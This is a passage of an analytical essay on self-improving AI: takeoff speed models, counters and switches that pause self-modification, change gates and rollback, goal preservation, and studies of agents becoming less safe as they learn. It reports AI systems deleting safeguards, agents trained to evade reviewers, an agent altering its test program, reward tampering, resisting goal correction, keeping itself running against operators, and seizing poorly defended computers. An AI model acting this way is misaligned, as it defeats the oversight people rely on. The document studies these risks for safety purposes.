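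### Takeoff by a fixed learner

Hall treated speed separately from learning ability, but speed alone could make the second premise false. He estimated that if a human-level AI never improved itself, ten years of hardware progress would still let the same software run 1,000 times as fast as a person at the same cost. It could take a college course in 10 minutes, write a book in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. People could not read its work fast enough to keep up, even though the system would be no cleverer than before.

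*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest case for a sharp takeoff without recursive self-improvement. Byrnes's evidence is that humans invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, and that people can learn a new field, such as industrial design, without changing that design. He expects someone to discover a comparably general learning algorithm, different from today's language models and needing far less computing power. He thinks it could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run.

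Byrnes explains his view with a formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Many people who expect a fast takeoff think improvement will get harder but AI researchers will supply rapidly growing effort. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once someone finds the right algorithm, so ordinary effort will be enough for a fast takeoff. Self-improvement might then shorten an already short takeoff.

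He lists several ways to go beyond the human level, including more neurons, higher speed and cloning. Adding neurons changes the architecture, although people could do that before training begins. Running the system faster or making more copies of it changes neither its architecture nor its update rule.

His favorite comparison is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person, but very little more to go far beyond it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay looked at a related program, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. This is strong evidence that a learner can quickly cross the top of the human range without redesigning itself.

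The Go example is weaker evidence about AGI because Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, whereas founding a company takes years and gives ambiguous feedback. The commenter also warned that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and thought it fairer to say that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. For AI matching top human experts, the commenter expected each tenfold increase in computing power to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. If that rate held throughout, an improvement as large as the one in Go, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take roughly 40,000 times the computing power.

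The commenter also expected the first versions of any new algorithm to be weak and inefficient, running on large clusters and perhaps combined with language models, which would spread the takeoff over a longer time. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* contains a similar objection to the idea that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the internet: the AI would probably have read most of it on the way to human level. Language models fit this objection well because they learn from vast amounts of text long before they match people at everything.

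Byrnes does not think language models will ever become autonomous researchers. He argued that a simple but powerful idea can go undiscovered for a long time, and cited the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. If he is wrong about language models, a fixed learner could take off without a similar discovery.

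A fixed learner could also gain from a sudden increase in computing power. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a hypothetical AI on 1,000 processors that would need 50 years to make the changes it had in mind. By taking over poorly defended computers, or renting more, it might obtain 10,000 times the computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that this might make it only ten times as fast, which would cut the 50 years to five. The AI then speeds up further by improving itself, but the first tenfold gain involves no self-improvement.

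Running more copies of a system may help less than making it faster. Yudkowsky noted that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together are not as capable as one human. Hall's argument from science suggests that copies become much more valuable once each one can do research and understand what the others have found. A builder could therefore see little benefit from running many copies of an early system but a large benefit from doing the same with its successor.

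### An illustrative growth model

A small model shows how these possibilities differ. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let K be a system's capability, with K = 1 at human level, and let e be its learning efficiency, here meaning the capability it gains per month:

dK/dt = e

Suppose that e starts at 0.1 in every case. If it stays there, capability grows at a constant rate, and K = 1 + 0.1t after t months. If e rises in proportion to capability, so that e = 0.1K, growth is exponential. If e rises faster than capability, for example as 0.1K², then

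K = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t)

which exceeds every finite value before the tenth month. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, associates a fast takeoff with growth of this type, in which capabilities might double in a month, then in a week, then in a day. The table adds a case in which every gain makes the next one harder.

| Learning efficiency | K after 1 month | Time to K = 2 | Time to K = 10 | Time to K = 100 |
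|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls: 0.1 ÷ K | 1.10 | 15 months | 41 years | 4,166 years |
| Fixed: 0.1 | 1.10 | 10 months | 7.5 years | 82.5 years |
| Proportional: 0.1K | 1.11 | 7 months | 23 months | 46 months |
| Faster: 0.1K² | 1.11 | 5 months | 9 months | 9.9 months |

In the last case, the system takes nine months to reach ten times human capability and only 27 more days to reach 100 times. No real system would become infinitely capable in the tenth month, because it would run out of hardware, energy or useful data first. After one month, the four systems in the table differ by less than 2%, so the builders could not tell from a short test which curve their system was following.

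If Lenat was right that knowing more makes learning faster, e can rise with K while the architecture and update rule stay the same, so blocking self-modification does not necessarily put a system on the "fixed" row. A self-modifying system can also be on that row, as Eurisko probably was. Blocking self-modification moves a system to a slower curve only if its efficiency kept rising because of redesign.

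Even constant growth can be too fast to follow. If the system with fixed efficiency runs 1,000 times as fast and its experience arrives 1,000 times as fast, it gains 100 units a month and reaches K = 100 in about 30 days, far sooner than the system with exponential growth does at normal speed. To make the second premise true, builders would therefore have to limit computing power, the number of copies and access to experience, as well as self-modification.

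The model cannot show which curve is realistic. Capability has no natural unit, and measuring it on a logarithmic scale would turn the exponential curve into a straight line. Yudkowsky used similar equations but didn't think solving them would describe a real self-improving AI. The equations are more useful for identifying what to measure.

Researchers could measure how learning efficiency changes as a system with a fixed design learns more. They could give it unfamiliar subjects of similar difficulty at different stages of its training and record how much experience it needed to learn each one. If the amount kept falling, the system would be getting better at learning without redesign. They could then repeat the test with self-modification allowed to see how much redesign added.

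The speed gained from extra computing power also matters. Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the computing power yields ten times the speed, which implies that 100 times the power yields only about three times the speed. If the same relation applied to Goertzel's hundredfold gain in software efficiency, that gain would also yield only about three times the speed. The speed-ups that laboratories have measured in their own research are also relevant, although they mostly concern the design of successor systems.

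Another unknown is how far AI is from being able to do all human work. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes an estimate of how much more effective computing power this would take than AI that can do only part of that work. Effective computing power combines hardware with better algorithms. Davidson put the gap at one to nine orders of magnitude, with about four the most likely. For comparison, about two orders of magnitude separate GPT-3 from GPT-4.

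The last quantity is the share of learning time spent waiting for the outside world. A system can read, write programs and prove theorems as fast as its hardware allows, but it can't make a crop grow or a clinical trial finish 1,000 times faster. If that share is a tenth, even infinitely fast thinking would make the system learn only ten times as fast. But while it waits, it could study mathematics and programming, which it can learn without outside experiments and which are the most useful subjects for designing AI.

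## Pausing self-modification at a chosen level

A system that studies programming while it waits may work out many ways to redesign itself before people are ready to consider any of them. The pacing argument's third premise is that the switch will keep self-modification paused until they are ready. The most detailed early plan for such a switch is the temporary halt that Yudkowsky called a "controlled ascent". He proposed it reluctantly, writing that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one.

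### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky's example is a primitive self-improving program similar to Eurisko. Special-purpose code counts the program's improvements, such as new heuristics and discoveries. On a normal day, the program makes 1,000 of these. In the simplest version, if the program makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the code pages the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts it down. The code checks the total after every improvement, because a program on a fast machine might improve a great deal in an hour.

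A more flexible version counts the improvements that no programmer has validated, however long they took to accumulate. A programmer validates them by pressing a button, which means roughly that the team has been watching and the program still looked fine half an hour ago. If someone does this at the end of each working day, the count stays far below 50,000. The whole team can also take a two-week vacation, since the program would normally make only 14,000 improvements in that time. If the program starts making 10,000 an hour and the programmers see no reason to slow it down, they can keep it at full speed by pressing the button often.

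In this version, the program keeps running when the count reaches 50,000 but stops pursuing self-improvement. If the count still reaches 51,000, the code saves the program's state and shuts it down. The margin of 1,000 allows for automatic learning. Yudkowsky expected almost every alarm to be false, with the program improving sharply once and then leveling off, but he thought programmers should be present even then. He recommended a counter for every recursively self-improving system because it is easy to build and requires no new research.

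The counter limits how far the program can change before someone looks at it, but it can't ensure they look carefully. At one minute each, 1,000 improvements made in a day would take almost 17 hours to review, about a day's work for two people. Reviewing 50,000 would take one person 104 eight-hour days. If the program made 10,000 improvements an hour, programmers could check only a sample or some overall measures before pressing the button.

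### When ordinary learning counts as improvement

The margin of 1,000 is enough if automatic learning adds improvements slowly, but in a tightly coupled system it adds them quickly. AERA, for example, learns by writing small programs. If each new program counts as an improvement, the count will rise for as long as AERA keeps learning, even if it doesn't deliberately try to improve itself. The table shows what happens if the count keeps rising at the same rate after the stop.

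| Rate of improvement | From last validation to the stop | From the stop to shutdown | Margin needed for a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 50 days | 1 day | 30,000 |
| 50,000 a day | 1 day | 29 minutes | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 an hour | 5 hours | 6 minutes | 7.2 million |

At the normal rate, the programmers have a day to respond before the pause becomes a shutdown. At 10,000 changes an hour, which is closer to the emergency the alarm is for, they have six minutes. A larger margin would give them more time, but one of 7.2 million would allow 144 times as many changes as had set off the alarm. They could also stop AERA from writing any new programs, but then they could teach it almost nothing.

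Loose coupling doesn't solve this problem by itself. The counter includes discoveries and better heuristics, so a fast learner with a fixed architecture would also trigger it. The builders of a loosely coupled system could keep two counts, one for what the system has learned and one for changes to its architecture or update rules. During a pause, they could set a high limit for the first and zero for the second. In AERA, where knowledge and learning methods are both programs, many events would belong in both counts.

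Builders of a system like AERA might do better to let it keep learning during the pause, but only as fast as they can review the results. The switch would then limit the pace of learning, and people would still control that pace as long as they read what they approved.

### Getting the system to agree

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter tracks the number of improvements, not their quality. It would miss a takeoff driven by a few very good improvements, or one in which the program reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He estimated that the counter would still provide 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort.

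The AI may also remove the safeguard, and this risk grows as the AI becomes more capable. A program that can read its own code may find the counter, mistake it for a bug and delete it. A more mature AI may notice that something has switched off its self-improvement and treat this as a fault to correct. Yudkowsky thought safeguards for such an AI must be cooperative, meaning that the AI's own goals give it a reason to accept them.

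Yudkowsky therefore proposed building on the AI's reason for improving itself, which is that it expects to do more good. The AI would also believe that it is fallible and that too much self-improvement without outside guidance might make it do harm. In his illustrative numbers, the value of further growth falls from +1,000 to −100 once the AI has made 50,000 unvalidated improvements. The AI then stops and calls the programmers, but keeps the improvements it has already made. At 51,000, the value falls to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis. For an AI of intermediate ability, he added an ordinary shutdown routine at 51,050 in case these reasons failed to stop it.

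An AI that accepted this reasoning could partly make up for the counter's failure to measure quality. It might notice improvements accumulating in some obscure part of itself and tell the programmers. But like the brake Goertzel and Pitt proposed, this one could fail if a rewrite changed the AI's goals.

The need for agreement also limits how long a pause can last. Yudkowsky thought that an AI on good terms with its programmers could accept a temporary delay until it could anticipate everything they might tell it. He doubted that any sound system of goals could justify a permanent delay, or a series of temporary ones that the AI decided was "simply an excuse for loss of nerve". This is a serious problem for the pacing argument, which proposes a series of delays. For each one, the builders would need a specific reason, such as an unfinished test, that a mature AI would find convincing.

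Yudkowsky also suspected that an AI able to work out on its own why it should pause would usually be designed well enough to handle a rapid ascent safely. If so, a pause is most useful for a less mature AI, which can accept its programmers' explanation but couldn't arrive at it alone. He thought such an AI would need only to believe that it can be wrong and to understand that its current goals are an approximation of what its programmers are trying to give it.

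### A switch in use

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The owner can prevent or limit this by choosing one of three modes. In "light" mode, the agent can't edit its own code. In "advanced" mode, it can make ordinary edits but not change the files that govern it. In "pro" mode, it can edit those files too, if the changes pass review.

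An agent can go on learning after its owner blocks changes to its code. With self-modification off and memory on, Ouroboros scored 0.2301 on CL-Bench, which tests how well agents learn over an ordered series of tasks. The same language model scored 0.1960 with only the history of earlier tasks in its prompt. Memory helped Ouroboros in several of the six subject areas, although some stored lessons were out of date and it sometimes retrieved lessons from the wrong area. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no matching run with self-modification on, so this result isn't enough to calculate the coupling measure C.

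Another instance of the agent, called Hope, ran with self-modification on for 161 days up to August 2026 and modified its own code 1,085 times. It interacted with about 3,600 people, who could suggest changes but not order them. A panel of language models reviewed its edits and recently blocked 63.5% of them. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share some of the agent's blind spots.

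Hope averaged fewer than seven self-modifications a day, so its count would have taken 20 years to reach a threshold of 50,000. Yudkowsky's threshold was 50 times a normal day's improvements, which for Hope would be about 337. Even that might be too many, because some changes can matter far more than others. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent free to choose its own language model could become more capable, or less willing to refuse harmful requests, through an ordinary change of settings, so they treat the choice of model as a change that needs auditing.

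Ouroboros combines the two kinds of safeguard that Yudkowsky wanted. The agent's written principles require it to accept shutdown, and a supervisor program outside the code it edits can end all the agent's processes without its cooperation. The agent also can't raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools. Razzhigaev and colleagues found no recorded case in which it resisted shutdown. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one line of agents far less capable than the mature AI that worried Yudkowsky.

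One incident shows why the stop command has to be outside the agent's code. Hope had a useful routine for rescuing unsaved work, which ran when nearly all such work was deleted, before an operator reset the system. An agent improving its own reliability might think it equally sensible to have a similar routine for keeping itself running, but that routine would work against the operator.

### Teaching and testing during a pause

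Controlled ascent is meant to give programmers time to finish the AI's values and its ability to correct those values. Loose coupling helps because the paused system can still learn. Its programmers can explain the pause, correct a bad moral judgment, and see whether the correction carries over to a new case. Yudkowsky considered it much safer to keep the AI awake than to shut it down, because after a shutdown the programmers would have to do a great deal of work without its help before they could safely wake it. He also expected some corrections to require changes to the source code, so the switch has to block the AI's changes to its architecture but allow the programmers' changes.

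The disadvantage of continued learning is that the system changes while people study it, so a test result from Monday may no longer hold on Friday. Niu and colleagues report that models learning from unlabeled data during use are at substantial risk of collapse because the signals they learn from are unreliable, and that the problem is worse over long periods. Researchers have improved stability considerably, but not yet enough for large-scale use in unfamiliar conditions.

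A paused system could also learn how to get its proposals approved. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave AI research agents the explicit aim of evading review. The agents adapted to reviewers' detailed feedback without their weights changing. A system with no such aim may never try this, but its builders might not know what its aims are. They could give it less detailed feedback, but that would also make it harder for an honest system to improve its proposals.

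Tight coupling avoids these problems, because one switch stops both learning and self-modification. The system doesn't change during the pause, so tests remain valid and no new habits build up. Its programmers can't teach it, but they can make a copy with learning and self-modification turned on, teach the copy, see what it does with the lessons and then delete it. Pu and colleagues recommend disposable copies for independent tests, partly to keep the results from influencing later changes. The original would learn nothing from this, so the programmers would have to repeat any useful lessons after the pause.

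Which kind of coupling is better therefore depends on what the pause is for. Stopping everything helps during a weekend of tests, but a system undergoing years of moral education has to be able to learn, and its builders have to accept that it will change while they examine it.

### The cost of waiting

Yudkowsky's threshold for a hard takeoff depends on computing power and skill at rewriting code, so finishing more of the safety work does not raise it. The system can still take off when the pause ends, and may do so faster than it would have before, because computing power becomes cheaper in the meantime. If the system can still learn during the pause, it may also become a better programmer and build up a list of redesigns to make afterward.

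The effect of cheaper computing depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose a system would need a year to climb from human level to a much higher level. Hall expected software to speed up by a factor of 1,000 in ten years. If the climb sped up as much, it would take about nine hours after a ten-year pause. If extra computing power instead adds as little speed as Yudkowsky guessed, the climb would take about two months after the same pause. A one-month pause would matter much less in either case, since computing power would grow by only about 6% at Hall's rate.

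If Yudkowsky was right about the threshold, builders could also slow the system by limiting its computing power, which doesn't require its agreement. They could keep the paused system on its old machines and add capacity in small steps afterward. Similarly, they could examine its list of redesigns and allow only one at a time.

These measures bind only the developer that adopts them. Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that if one nation slowed its AGI research, others would very likely speed theirs up to gain an economic advantage. They also thought secret AGI work would be much harder to detect than nuclear weapons tests. A company that pauses its system faces similar pressure from competitors. The pressure is weaker if the system is loosely coupled, because it can keep learning new jobs during the pause and its owner loses only the gains from redesign.

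### Deciding which changes to allow

To end a pause, the builders have to decide which changes to allow. *Creating Friendly AI* had the builders press a button that approved everything up to half an hour earlier. Recent advice is to examine each change before it takes effect. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate proposing changes, selecting one and putting it into effect. They point out that success on one task shows that a change is useful there, but not that the system should use it more widely.

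Luo and colleagues recommend that no changeable part of a system should both propose a change and judge it. They describe a simulated robot that saved its own program for checking whether it had succeeded. The program counted 699 later attempts as successes, but 91% of them were failures. The robot ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two otherwise similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. A mistake in the program was enough to mislead all the robot's later learning, even without any intent to cheat.

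*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that in nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys, an automatic process measures improvement, but people still audit the results and control what goes into use. Systems that generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review are rare. This supports the pacing argument, although people may find it harder to keep this role as changes come faster.

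A gate, meaning a rule for accepting or rejecting changes, can reject good changes as well as bad ones. Luo and colleagues describe an artificial test in which a very cautious gate accepted no updates and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, the system learned better when it adopted every update than when it used either gate. But in another simulated experiment, a robot agent that accepted every revision got worse within a few rounds. When it kept only revisions that beat the current version, its success rate rose from 51% to 67%. Whether a gate helps depends on how many of the proposed changes are harmful and how well the tests can identify them.

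Even an accurate gate will eventually make a mistake if it makes enough decisions. Suppose it has a 1% chance of accepting any given harmful change. If the system proposes 100 harmful changes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Pu and colleagues describe methods that set a limit on the chance of error over the whole series and divide it among the decisions. For example, a total limit of 5% could allow 2.5% for the first decision and 1.25% for the second, halving each time after that. By the tenth decision, the allowance is about 0.005%, so the builders need far stronger evidence than at the start. Other divisions shrink the allowance more slowly, but it has to approach zero if the series never ends. In the pacing argument's cycle of pauses, later rounds would therefore need more testing than earlier ones, even if the changes were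 no more dangerous.

### Undoing a bad change

If the builders can reverse a change, they may be willing to test it less thoroughly beforehand. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared reversing changes with testing them beforehand, using an agent with frozen weights that wrote new skills after each round of command-line tasks. When the agent kept every skill, its success rate on 50 tasks rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, then fell to 50% in the fifth, by which time it had 179 skills.

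With a gate, the rate rose in every round and reached 72% with only 37 skills. The gate blocked each new skill until the skill had passed checks on its format, its content and its effect on a separate set of tasks. It then tested whether the skills that passed worked well together. Without this last test, the final rate was 64%, because skills that are harmless on their own can contain conflicting advice.

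Removing bad skills afterward was much less effective. The agent had lost 12.3 percentage points since its peak, and deleting the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of them. Deleting those eight and every skill derived from them recovered 6.7. One faulty skill, for resolving conflicts in the version-control system Git, had already influenced two later skills, which kept causing failures after the original was deleted.

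An operator who had saved a copy of all the skills after the third round could have undone such damage, although Shang and colleagues conclude that it is irreversible. Restoring the copy would have brought back the agent that scored about 62%, but the operator would have lost whatever the agent learned later, including anything useful. The figures are also imprecise, since the fall from 62% to 50% amounts to six of the 50 tasks, and the agent had derived its skills from those same tasks.

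In the experiment, the agent's weights and code stayed fixed while it collected skills, so most of what went wrong came from ordinary learning. Blocking only self-modification would not have prevented the decline. A long pause that leaves learning on therefore needs gates and saved copies for what the system learns, as well as for any changes to its design.

Loose coupling might let operators restore an old architecture without losing the knowledge the system has gained since. Luo and colleagues warn that an old controller may not work with a newer memory or model, so they recommend restoring a set of versions known to be compatible. This may lose some recent knowledge even in a loosely coupled system. In a tightly coupled system, knowledge and learning methods revert together, so operators lose everything learned since the last saved copy.

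Restoring a saved copy of the system does not undo what it has already done in the world. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that crushes an object. An AGI might have sent messages, spent money or started programs on other computers. Pu and colleagues therefore recommend checking that stopping the system also stops its queued actions and any other processes it has delegated work to. They also recommend repeating the stop and rollback tests after the system has used a revised improvement procedure, because the revision may have changed what the controls can affect. There is little evidence about whether repairs last. Chen and colleagues found many studies of how to block or contain a harmful change, but few that repaired a system, let it start adapting again and checked whether the problem returned.

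## Whether goals and safety tests hold after a rewrite

Repairs and gates depend on tests, and the results of those tests have to remain good evidence about the system after each change. The pacing argument's fourth premise is that what people learn from tests during a pause stays true after the next round of self-modification.

Suppose an agent has refused to bypass a permission check in all of 1,000 test tasks and has kept refusing through a month of further learning. The tests are evidence about its current behavior, which depends on its knowledge θ and its structure A. The month is evidence about its update rule U, because rewards for finished tasks did not teach the agent to bypass the check. If the agent then replaces U, it may pass all 1,000 tasks again the same day, because θ has not changed yet. But the month of learning was evidence about the old rule, and under the new one the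 same rewards might teach the agent to bypass permission checks within a week.

Gong and colleagues warn that safety tests designed for one update procedure may miss the changes its successor produces. In one of their examples, the tests look for a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, but the agent learns to alter the program that runs the tests. They recommend measuring each change against a fixed reference:

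Δr = r(new version; J\*, E\*) − r(old version; J\*, E\*)

Here r is the rate of one specific kind of harm, and J\* and E\* are a judge and a set of test conditions held fixed for both versions. If the old version bypasses a check in 2 of 100 tasks and the new one does so in 7, Δr is 0.05, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. A fixed judge makes the two rates comparable but misses the same kinds of failure in both versions, so testers also have to search for new kinds. When they find one, they should check saved copies of earlier versions for it, since it may predate the change they suspect of causing it.

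### How learning shifts motives

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that any kind of learning, not just a rewrite, can change what a system pursues. If so, blocking self-modification would not be enough to ensure that earlier safety test results still hold.

They call one form "motivation drift". Things that predict a reward become rewarding in themselves, which is how people come to want money, and some people go on to collect stamps while their neighbors go hungry. In "representation drift", the goal stays the same but the learner's concepts change. Someone who wants to protect pets will start to protect cows after deciding that cows are pets. Yudkowsky's problem of how to identify diamonds under a new theory of matter is another example. An AI that aims to make people happy might start with conventional kindness and later conclude that forcing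 heroin on them achieves the goal better.

The remedies work against each other. Hard-wiring the goals stops motivation drift, but designers must then specify the goals completely, and the system's growing intelligence can't help interpret them. That makes representation drift more dangerous. Letting value spread by association gives some protection, because a Christian who loses faith may continue to help the poor if helping has become worthwhile in itself. But the same flexibility allows motivation drift and makes an agent more likely to tamper with its own rewards or, if it values rabbits, to simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

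Herd and colleagues support this mainly with human analogies, and they say their analysis is far from certain. If they are right, a test of a learning system's motives becomes less reliable over time even if its architecture stays the same.

### When an agent protects its goals

A deliberate rewrite might be safer than gradual drift because the agent can consider the consequences first. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent has a reason to preserve its goals, since a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when this holds.

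In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and also chooses the policy (its rule for selecting actions) or the utility function (its scoring of outcomes) that it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time. Whether it makes harmful ones depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Scores the future with | Expects its future actions to follow | Result |
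|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Adopts a function that gives everything a perfect score |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent to modifications, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The modified policy | Makes only harmless modifications |

For example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent submits the command. A realistic one evaluates each action a by

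Q(a) = E[u(next outcome) + γV(future under the policy that a installs)]

where u is its current utility function, V is the value of the future by that same function, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. After the command, the agent would have no reason to make good moves. Its current function gives that future a low score, so it doesn't submit the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

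The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the information that reaches it. A realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. In the model, ordinary learning is also part of one unchanging policy, because a policy can respond to the agent's whole history. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the kinds of drift that Herd and colleagues describe.

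The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show how much can go wrong if it doesn't. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point per step, and its choices are always within ε of the best by its own discounted reckoning. In the worst case, the value it loses from step t onward is

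min(ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹, 1 ÷ (1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent could earn, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. With ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.10 at step 23, and the full 10 by step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the start, it gives a loss of 10 at step 67 less weight than an immediate loss of 0.01, so a slightly imperfect agent may accept a modification that causes the later loss. The loss grows more slowly if the agent is more patient. With γ = 0.99 and an error that is the same fraction of the maximum, the agent doesn't lose everything until step 689.

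Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. With the same ε and γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points. The loss doesn't grow, because the agent makes only modifications that look good by its almost correct standards.

These are worst cases, with unlimited self-modification and nobody to correct the agent. Regular pauses could let people catch the loss while it is small, provided that tests can detect it and the agent accepts repairs. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist changes to it. An agent meant to learn its values from people may rewrite itself to stop learning, since by its current values any others would be worse. If an agent preserves its goals, test results about them stay valid, but the faults those tests reveal are harder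 to correct. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should regard its current goals as an approximation to avoid this conflict.

### GOLEM

Builders could also put the goals in a part of the system that never changes. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), Goertzel described "goal drift", in which an AGI revises its code and inadvertently ends up with different goals. As a solution, he proposed GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, which can surround many kinds of AGI. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) argues informally that such a system may keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent.

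His earlier blog post *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (2010) describes a similar design part by part. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals.

| Part | Function | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores possible futures by how well they fulfill the goal | No |
| Tester | Checks predictors against records of the past | No |
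| Metaprogram | Selects the three parts below and divides computing resources among the searches for them | No |
| Predictor | Estimates which futures a program would lead to | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Operating program | Controls what the system does | Yes |

Suppose the goal is to keep a laboratory's samples cold. The searcher finds a new operating program, the predictor estimates what would happen if the system ran it, and the goal evaluator scores the possible outcomes against the goal. If the program has the highest expected score, the metaprogram installs it. The metaprogram also looks for better predictors and searchers, so almost everything that makes the system intelligent can improve. The goal also includes preserving this arrangement, so a program likely to tamper with the evaluator should get a low score.

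Goertzel conjectured that such a system provably keeps its goals if its evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He started a proof but did not finish it. He thought it was harder to build an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes but preserves the goal's spirit. If the evaluator is a second system of the same kind, it needs its own evaluator, and the series has to end with people, fixed code or something else outside the design.

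The dilemma that Herd and colleagues describe still applies when these parts are fixed. As predictors improve, they may represent the world in concepts that the old evaluator can't interpret. The tester has a related weakness: it checks predictors against records of the past, but a far more capable operating program could create unprecedented situations. The records also need protection, since a false history could make a bad predictor look good. Still, with a design like this, builders would know exactly which parts to lock and inspect, and those locks would stay in place after a pause ended.

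In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) no longer insists on fixed goals. He proposes metagoals, or goals about the system's own goals, that would either keep those goals stable or moderate how they change. If the goals could change, builders would need to know how quickly they were changing, and a safety test result would be useful only until the goals had changed too much.

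### Safety drift in current agents

Nobody can test these designs on an AGI yet, but researchers can measure whether today's agents stay safe as they change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow to improve their performance, and looked for unintended harm from those changes.

Every model tested became less safe after its weights were updated by training on tasks the models had generated themselves. Measurements every 10 steps over 200 steps of training showed a gradual decline, and safety fell even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate test, a computer-use agent at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but it did neither after training on a curriculum it had chosen for itself.

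Shao and colleagues studied the effect of memory on a coding agent with frozen weights. The agent spent three rounds solving programming problems and summarizing useful strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code than before, although the strategies came from ordinary programming work.

A fixed search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds revising the workflow, the steps an agent followed on coding problems. The best workflow, which did not look dangerous, generated three answers and chose among them. When the request was harmful, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. In one case, it picked an answer that could communicate with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation.

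The memory and workflow experiments used the same set of harmful requests:

| What changed | Language model | Refusals | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points in the agent with the new memory and by about 31 in the agent with the new workflow. Relative to their starting rates, the drops were 45% and 85%, so which agent lost more depends on the measure. The agents also used different models and started from very different levels of safety. A fair comparison would give the same experience to identical copies of one agent. One copy could only add memories, another could also rewrite its workflow, and a third could rewrite its update procedure as well. None of the agents in these experiments rewrote its update procedure,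 the kind of change that most worries Gong and colleagues.

The results show that learning can make a safety test out of date without any rewrite, and that safety can decline suddenly. Shao and colleagues tested an agent every 10 rounds in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. Its safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, so builders who examined it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

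Shao and colleagues also wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models with these memories often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the user. One medical agent offered a gunshot victim reassurance and suggested deep breaths. Without the memories, none of the models acted unsafely in these cases. The test shows that such memories can mislead an agent, but because they were handwritten, it doesn't show how often an agent would accumulate them by itself.

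Tools carried a similar risk. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could create a tool for a harmless job and then had to do a similar job where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. Some tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agents used them without the necessary checks. Testing those tools on their own would have missed the problem.

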